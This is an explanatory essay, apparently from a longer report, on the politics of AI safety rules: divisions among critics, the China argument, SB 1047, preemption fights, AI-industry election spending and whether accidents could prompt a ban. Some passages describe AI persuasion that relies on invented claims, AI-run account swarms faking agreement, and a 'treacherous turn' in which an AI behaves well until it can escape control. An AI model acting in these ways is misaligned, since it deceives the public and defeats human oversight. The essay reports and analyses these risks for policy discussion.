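The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium of at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also worry about AI but study harms it already causes, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers.

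In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the picture of two opposed camps in this dispute is partly a caricature, since many people hold views from both. But they also find real differences. People focused on extinction generally think that AI will eventually escape human control if development continues, while those focused on present harms consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The first group tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas the second gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

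The two groups also come from different academic fields and often haven't worked together, which makes it easier for them to suspect each other. Some critics accuse the extinction camp of elitism as well as distraction. Its members complain that those critics mock their arguments instead of answering them.

Yet both groups want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and believe that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. Suppose 35 senators would support independent testing of AI to prevent discrimination, and another 25 would support it to prevent a catastrophe. Together they have the 60 votes that most bills need. If each group refuses to support a bill associated with the other's cause, neither gets any testing.

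There seems to be no public evidence that anyone organised this split. The groups' different forecasts and values are enough to explain it. A company that opposes both kinds of rule might benefit from the quarrel and could quote one group against the other, but this doesn't show that the company started it. Bristow and colleagues see people with mixed views as a remedy, because they don't belong wholly to either group and so can explain each to the other.

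AI companies are divided as well. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. Several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, but the industry is still divided.

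The companies' public disagreements over bills to restrict the publication of powerful AI models are ordinary politics. Commercial interests explain some of the disagreement, since such a rule would hurt a company that gives its models away and might help one that charges for access. But each side also has honest arguments, because open models can weaken monopolies and can also reach people who would misuse them.

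### The claim that China will not stop

The argument that China will keep developing AI whatever other countries do could divide people who agree that AI is dangerous. TIME reported in 2024 that technology executives and lobbyists had repeatedly warned that American regulation could give China the advantage. They had an obvious interest in persuading people and promoted this division openly, but many people with no money at stake also believe the claim.

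China's past conduct partly supports both sides. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These agreements show that China will discuss the dangers of AI with its rivals. But neither limits how powerful an AI system may become, so they are little evidence that China would accept such a limit.

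The claim that China will race can also help to make itself true. If Americans race because they believe it, Chinese officials can point to this as a reason to race too.

Doubt about China, even when justified, is a stronger reason to reject some policies than others. Suppose the United States would gain 10 if both countries stopped and lose 4 if it stopped alone. It should stop first only if it thinks the chance that China will follow is above about 29 per cent. It could instead offer a treaty that binds neither country until both join. If it would lose 1 by negotiating, whatever the outcome, the offer is worth making when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is willing to stop should therefore reject a halt by the United States alone but support the negotiations.

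This assumes that each country could detect cheating. If China could sign the treaty and secretly carry on, the United States might suffer the same loss as if it had stopped alone. So the dispute is partly about inspections, and better ways of monitoring chips or data centres could change people's minds about the treaty even if their view of China's intentions stayed the same.

How much China divides the public also depends on how the choice is worded. In a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned the survey. Its question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China had a reason to choose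 it. When asked in the Politico poll described earlier about slowing down at the risk of falling behind, Americans split.

### How much disinformation matters

The number of false messages doesn't measure how many minds they change. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that public debate exaggerates the problem. They wrote that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated among a small fringe already motivated to look for it. They also found too little evidence to blame social media for broad problems such as polarisation.

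Russia's campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election fits this account. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1 per cent of the users they studied accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to posts from Russian accounts. They also found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and later changes in attitudes or voting. But Budak and colleagues note that most research covers the United States and western Europe, and that effects may be larger elsewhere.

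AI could change this because it can hold a conversation with each person. In a 2025 study by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They discussed British policies by text with people who had rated their agreement beforehand. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

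The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and responded almost at once. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing false claims. A campaign that doesn't care about the truth would therefore lose little by using AI to make up claims.

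The effects faded, though. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

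Even with these findings, the effect on the public as a whole could be small. If AI held one such conversation with 5 per cent of a country's adults and each kept a shift of 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about a tenth of a point. Reaching even that many people would be difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid.

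But an opponent who needs to turn only one veto player doesn't have to move average opinion. He could target voters in a wavering senator's state during the last days before a vote, when the effect is close to its peak. AI persuasion looks most worrying in this situation, although no experiment has yet tested it on the politics of AI safety.

The companies that build AI could have a further advantage, because they decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this concern about political contests in general. In a dispute over AI rules, these companies would also have a stake in the outcome.

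Coordinated AI accounts could influence people more by faking agreement than by winning arguments. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that groups of AI-run accounts could keep stable identities, join communities and create the impression that many people share a view. This is a forecast, but text from older, weaker AI has already passed as comments from the public. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments to a government consultation on Idaho's health programme, more than half of the total. People who later saw a sample couldn't reliably tell them from human comments. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

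Legislators may have trouble spotting messages written by AI. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by an AI model from 2020. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's emails. A reply suggests that the legislator took the sender for a voter, though it doesn't mean that she changed her mind.

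## How campaign money was used in the fight over American AI rules

Opponents of a law may win a wavering senator's vote if they make her think she could lose the next election by supporting it, whatever she believes about the danger. American AI companies and their investors began to spend heavily on elections in 2025, after fights over AI rules in California and in Congress.

### California's SB 1047

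SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, a size that probably no company had yet reached. Under the final version, the developer of such a model would have had to:

- write a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year;
- guard the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control;
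- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Some venture capitalists falsely claimed that under the bill, developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. An early version included a perjury provision, but only for lying to the state about a model's safety, and legislators later removed it. A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, listed the prison claim among several misrepresentations of the bill.

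The claim that SB 1047 would crush start-ups was more debatable. Hardly any start-ups spend $100 million on training one model, so few would have had to comply. But many build their products on models that larger companies publish for free, and those companies might have stopped publishing them for fear of lawsuits. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm open models and university research. Her objection had some merit, because a company that published a model would have stayed partly responsible for versions that other people modified cheaply.

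Newsom objected that the bill sorted models by size. He argued that it could miss small, specialised models that were dangerous while burdening large ones that did harmless work, and so give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Someone who fully accepted the danger could make either argument, since both concern the remedy. Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much these arguments influenced him and how much the companies' lobbying did.

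### A law to override every state

Defeating an AI bill in one state doesn't stop other states from passing their own. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that dislikes such laws can fight them state by state, or it can ask Congress to override them all with one law, which is called federal preemption.

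In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop this moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The margin of the Senate vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea, because few politicians want to be on record supporting a measure that is sure to fail. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, had been negotiating over a five-year version until the day before the vote. When the deal collapsed, he voted for removal along with almost everyone else.

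The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, gave the main objection in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026): "you can't preempt something with nothing." Supporters kept trying to override state rules, and some later proposals offered more in return.

| Date | Attempt to override state laws | Result |
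|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law passed |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill freezing state laws on AI development for three years, in return for audits and published safety plans | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
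| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override some state laws | Still a proposal when the commission sought comments |

None of these attempts had produced a statute by the end of November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But the federal government can pressure states without one. Under the executive order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's governor had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it.

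In Utah, the White House opposed a bill from a member of its own party, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it with no votes against. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

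### How money influences lawmakers who never face it

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The cryptocurrency industry showed how a super PAC could serve a single industry. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. The advertisements attacked her character and didn't mention cryptocurrency. She lost, perhaps for other reasons, but politicians considering cryptocurrency rules could see what had happened to her.

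A threat like this can deter far more legislators than the group making it could afford to campaign against. Suppose a group has $16 million, enough to spend $8 million against each of two legislators, and each campaign lowers its target's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. A legislator who sponsors a bill alone can expect to be a target and lose the full 20 points. If 50 legislators sponsor it together, each has a 4 per cent chance of being a target and loses less than one point on average. The threat therefore works mainly by discouraging legislators from being the first to sponsor a bill, and if none does, the group keeps its $16 million.

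Groups also spend money on candidates who would probably win without it. A donor who backs someone with a 95 per cent chance of winning hardly changes the result, but the winner may be more willing to take the donor's calls. Such access is particularly useful for stopping laws, which, as NDTV Profit notes, is much easier than passing them. But the difficulty of passing laws also works against the AI industry, because much of it wants Congress to pass one overriding state AI rules. If Congress does nothing, the states can keep legislating.

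### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and borrowed Fairshake's methods. Its largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. HR NEWS (2026), which draws on an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the group consists of a main super PAC, one affiliate that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a non-profit that can run advertisements without naming its donors. Meta set up its own super PACs.

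Public First started a few months later to oppose it and has a similar structure. It wants the most advanced AI developers to be more open about safety and opposes overriding state laws. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead it.

Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's non-profit arm raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). HR NEWS reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets the group spend more of its other funds on campaigning.

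| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | Replace them with one national framework | Keep them |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's report a few days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Nobody seems to have published a later count. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk (more than $445 million) and Fairshake ($166 million).

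### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. As a member of New York's state assembly, he had written the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful AI models. In June 2026 he ran in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. HR NEWS puts Public First's spending at $13.2 million. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won the primary, leading Bores by 39 per cent to 35 with most of the votes counted.

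This was a victory for Leading the Future, but its money may not have been the cause. In the AI fight, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by a wide margin. Lasher also had the backing of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg supported spent $10 million on him. Some observers thought the attacks on Bores helped him by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry.

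The primary was not a vote on AI rules either. One of the network's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration officials use. A Democrat could vote against him for that reason and still want stricter AI laws.

Other legislators could draw opposite conclusions from the race. A sponsor of AI rules had lost after an industry group promised to make an example of him, but he had also attracted millions of dollars he would not otherwise have received. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Being the first to sponsor AI rules is less dangerous when a second network is ready to defend the sponsor.

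The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### Why counting winners doesn't measure influence

A win rate of 41 out of 48 depends heavily on which candidates a group picks. If 40 of the 48 each had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance, we would expect about 41 wins even if the money made no difference. A group that raised the chances of ten outsiders from 10 to 30 per cent would win only about three races, but its support would account for about two of those wins.

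Leading the Future backed many likely winners. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes the group's support for Republican front-runners in Senate primaries in Louisiana and Oklahoma, both safely Republican states. HR NEWS reports that by late October the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into competitive general-election races.

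A large national swing towards the Democrats also makes the results harder to interpret. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). CBS News (2026) attributes the swing mainly to the economy and to voters' judgement of President Trump. The swing defeated some candidates who had looked safe. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Public First's record also suffered because several of the Republicans it supported lost.

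The swing against Republicans makes it easy to exaggerate AI's part in their defeats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records that favoured the AI industry, but it gives no comparable figure for the Republicans who kept their seats. If the share was similar among them, the defeats show only that Republicans did badly.

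Winning candidates may also ignore the people who paid for their campaigns. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, but he backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

The punishment strategy aims to deter legislators from pursuing AI bills, so election results can't show whether the money had much influence or little. A legislator who quietly drops a bill because she remembers the attack on Bores leaves no record of her decision. Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing how many AI bills legislators in safe and vulnerable seats proposed before and after the attack. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

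### What the exit polls asked

Many commentators took the exit polls as proof that voters had punished the AI industry. The result depends on the question.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres mattered to the person's vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
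| Puck poll, June | The person's top two issues, from a list | 1% chose AI first, 4% first or second |

The exit poll figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the October figure from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the June figures from Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). The figures are consistent with one another, because a voter can call prices, immigration, health care and data centres all major factors but can name only one issue as the most important.

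Press accounts also differ on what the exit poll asked about. Nazzaro and Frazin refer only to data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refers to "AI and data centers". This matters because a voter who worries that data centres will raise her electricity bill may have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction. CBS and NBC both reported that more than half of voters called the issue a major factor, but they may have been reporting the same poll, because a single company ran the exit polls for both networks and several other news organisations in 2025.

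Voters may call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats had less of an advantage because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements.

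Local ballots provide firmer evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. Voters sided with the industry on only one or two of about 40 measures to restrict data centres, which shows strong opposition in the places that voted. But towns where people were already angry were more likely to hold a vote, and none of the measures dealt with the safety of AI models.

### Advertisements and paid influencers

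Scripps News found that by the time Bores lost, groups linked to Leading the Future had paid for television advertisements, text messages or letters in 36 congressional races. In late 2025, Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI framework. Candidates also made AI an issue in their own advertisements. Annie Andrews, who defeated Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline".

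Both sides have paid people with large online audiences. In 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that Build American AI was funding influencers to promote American AI and present China's as a threat. On the other side, ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, sponsored a 2025 video on SciShow, a popular science channel, about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, also pays online creators to make material about AI risks.

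Both count as propaganda in the sense defined earlier, which includes true messages. Many of these creators probably already agreed with their sponsors. The more important difference is whether viewers know about the money. SciShow named its sponsor, but a non-profit can pay influencers without revealing its donors, and American election rules don't clearly require influencers to label paid political posts. A viewer may then count five paid videos as five independent opinions and overestimate how many people share the view.

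### State laws that AI companies supported

Some AI companies have supported state laws, so the fight isn't simply between the industry and its critics. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require developers to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

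New York's governor signed Bores's RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it, while asking for a federal law. Yet Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the largest donors to the network that spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who wrote the act. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI may have accepted the act because it had become hard to avoid. Still, a legislator trying to learn what OpenAI wanted would have received contradictory signals.

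Other parts of the industry kept opposing AI rules. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Financial interests explain some of these divisions. A venture capital firm may own shares in hundreds of small companies that use AI and would dislike having to follow different rules in each of the fifty states. A developer that already writes safety reports loses little if its rivals have to write them too. Anthropic's support for regulation can therefore be sincere and also good for its business.

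The split changed who could threaten whom, but it didn't widen the range of policies that had rich backers. Both networks promote AI. They fought over openness, audits and the powers of states, but neither campaigned for a halt. A legislator who proposed one could expect opposition from Leading the Future and couldn't count on Public First for protection.

### Congress and the states after the election

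Within weeks of the election, a sponsor proposed changes to the House bill that was closest to what the industry wanted. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covered only developers of the largest models and would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to make the federal rules a minimum standard, so that states could be stricter but not more lenient. Her version also adds audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

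If a federal law set only a minimum standard, the industry would lose much of its reason for wanting one, since companies would still have to follow stricter state rules. The head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that what mattered was a consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). All three speakers at the 1 December debate agreed that AI needed more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it.

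More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to draft bills and respond to AI incidents. Members of both parties also supported using the annual defence bill to tighten limits on selling AI chips to China. Democrats disagreed about who should lead on AI, and some incoming committee heads lobbied against a special AI committee that would have reduced their powers.

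When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 that most bills need. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him will take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes to pass an AI law, though they can hold hearings and demand documents on their own.

States face fewer obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all campaigned for a hard line on data centres, and Nazzaro and Frazin add that Gina Hinojosa of Texas promised to halt data centre construction. Some Republicans also support state AI laws. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's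 coming legislative session, this time as a senator.

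## Whether accidents produce agreement

A serious AI accident might persuade people that the danger is real, and since everyone would see the same news, each person would also know that others had seen it. Arguments about the danger reach people one at a time, and opponents can counter each argument with an advertisement or an expert of their own. They would find an accident harder to answer. Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" for an accident or near-accident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger to many people at once.

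An accident's publicity could matter as much as its power to persuade. If secret intelligence had convinced two governments of a threat, each might still wait for the other to act. A public accident could prompt both to act, even if it was weaker evidence than the secret reports, because it would create something close to common knowledge of the threat.

### The room that filled with smoke

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then released smoke through a vent in the wall. Of those alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who shared the room with two actors who pretended not to care. The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

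If three students each had a 75 per cent chance of acting and didn't influence one another, at least one would act in about 98 per cent of groups. Someone acted in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), blames pluralistic ignorance. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the other two were worried, and saw that they looked calm too. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, suggests instead that people notice less when others are around and unconsciously count on them to deal with any problem. The difference matters for AI because someone who is afraid of looking foolish needs to learn that others are worried too, whereas someone who expects others to act may relax after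 learning this.

Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people find it easier to walk out when they hear an alarm. Yudkowsky argues that this is because an alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is socially acceptable. He also argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as people can. In his view, there may be warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

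One of his reasons is that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Impressive results are also ambiguous. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, the win mainly showed that chess required less intelligence than they had supposed.

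Experts may not have thought about the question carefully either. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about whether milestones, such as winning at chess, show that AGI is near. An accident with victims would be more direct evidence of danger than a milestone, which hurts nobody, so his argument leaves more room for a warning shot than his title suggests.

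### Concern that grows without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she denies that they need an alarm to overcome it or that alarms reliably work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in its restaurant, where some diners had apparently been unwilling to leave before paying or finishing their meals.

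Grace thinks concern usually grows in small steps. For example, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next a little less embarrassing, much as each rioter in Granovetter's model makes it easier for the next to join.

Her examples include the ozone layer. In 1976 the American National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain industrial gases were destroying it, and several countries then banned some uses of them. This apparent alarm existed only because a smaller group had already become worried and investigated. The bombing of Hiroshima was perhaps the closest to a signal that the whole world received together, but Japan still had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

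Worry about AI has grown more in the gradual way Grace describes. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed their warning about extinction without an accident to prompt them, and their signatures made the subject much more respectable. Grace admits, though, that slow escalation may not be enough. It is more likely to work against a danger that takes decades to arrive than against one that takes a few years.

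She also points out that fire alarms work partly because people prepare for them. Someone who writes an evacuation rule years before any fire does not look frightened. When the alarm rings, everyone else can leave because the rule requires it, whatever they think of the risk. The equivalent for AI would be a rule, agreed in advance, that a developer must stop if its system does a specified thing. The rule would probably need an outside authority behind it, because a company can rewrite a rule it made for itself.

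### What kind of accident could lead to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of three routes by which the world might ban very powerful AI. An accident could convince people of the danger and help them coordinate by making one response stand out. If a particular capability caused a disaster, governments might all think of banning it without discussing it first. Game theorists call such an obvious shared choice a Schelling point.

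According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident can produce agreement only if it is large enough, an AI system clearly caused it, and it is hard to blame on a fault that engineers could easily have removed.

Size involves a trade-off. A tiny accident is likely to happen but unlikely to change much, while survivors of an accident that killed half of humanity would surely agree to a ban, but such an accident is much less likely. The following figures are invented to show how the trade-off works:

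| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few deaths | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Thousands of deaths | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |
| A million deaths | 3% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Half of humanity | 0.1% | 95% | about 0.1% |

The accidents in the middle rows add the most to the chance of a ban, but the four rows total less than 3 per cent. Someone who thinks thousands of deaths would be enough to shock governments into a ban would get a much higher total.

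A near-accident might also produce agreement, if people believed they had only just escaped. Cappelen and colleagues mention that supporters of a ban could fake an accident. That would be disinformation, and if anyone exposed it, the public would have good reason to distrust the next real warning.

The condition about fixable faults is probably the hardest to meet, because almost every accident has some immediate cause that engineers can remove. An accident can also divide people who used to agree. Suppose two ministers both think there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI has deep flaws which nobody knows how to fix. One thinks a serious accident is 30 per cent likely if the flaws are deep and 10 per cent likely if they aren't, so after an accident she should raise her estimate to 43 per cent. The other expects early accidents with any new technology and thinks one is 30 per cent likely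 either way, so he should stay at 20 per cent.

A second accident could bring the two ministers closer together. Engineers have removed the fault that caused the first one, so both ministers think a repeat is only 3 per cent likely if AI's flaws are fixable, but 30 per cent likely if they are deep. If a second accident happens, her estimate that the flaws are deep rises to 88 per cent and his to 71. Repeated accidents can therefore persuade people who had a reasonable excuse for ignoring the first.

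### Objections to relying on accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred note that if accidents alert people to a threat, preventing small ones may leave the public complacent and make a ban less likely. By their account, Cappelen and colleagues suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible, since it would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed.

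The problem remains when we count lives. On the invented figures above, a policy that made a million-death accident one percentage point more likely would cause 10,000 deaths on average and raise the chance of a ban by 0.4 percentage points. If a ban had more than a 1 in 3,200 chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, the policy would save lives overall, on average. Anyone who strongly believes in the danger could talk themselves into permitting terrible accidents this way, which seems a good reason to have a firm rule against permitting them.

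Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the strategy would work. If an AI system killed a few people, those who profit from AI could call it a technical glitch. If it nearly destroyed humanity, it might be too late to control the technology. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also find it hard to use it convincingly.

They think the biggest problem is that there may be no serious warning shot. A dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". In that case, people waiting for an accident would wait too long.

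Their own plan, which relies on anger over job losses, has a similar ethical problem because it requires people to allow, or even hasten, mass unemployment. They concede that this is at least "ethically dubious" but consider it better than permitting accidents.

### What earlier disasters changed

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a shock that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out a stricter definition that Thomas Birkland gave in 1997. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or reveal the possibility of harm, usually to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Meeting this last requirement comes close to making the event common knowledge.

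Birkland's *After Disaster* studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. But this attention starts a contest in which some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. After an oil spill, environmentalists may demand new rules for every tanker, while the shipowner has reason to talk about one captain's mistake.

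Some disasters have led quickly to new rules. The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. DeLeo and colleagues explain that the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, so legislators had been arguing about what to do well before it happened. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to tighter aviation security around the world.

School shootings in the United States also attract enormous attention, but they often lead to no changes in the law. Each side already has its own explanation, such as easy access to guns or poor treatment of mental illness, and tries to make it prevail over competing ones. A shooting therefore gives both sides more reason to press for what they already wanted. Disasters seem to produce rules most readily when there is already a remedy that most of the people in charge could accept.

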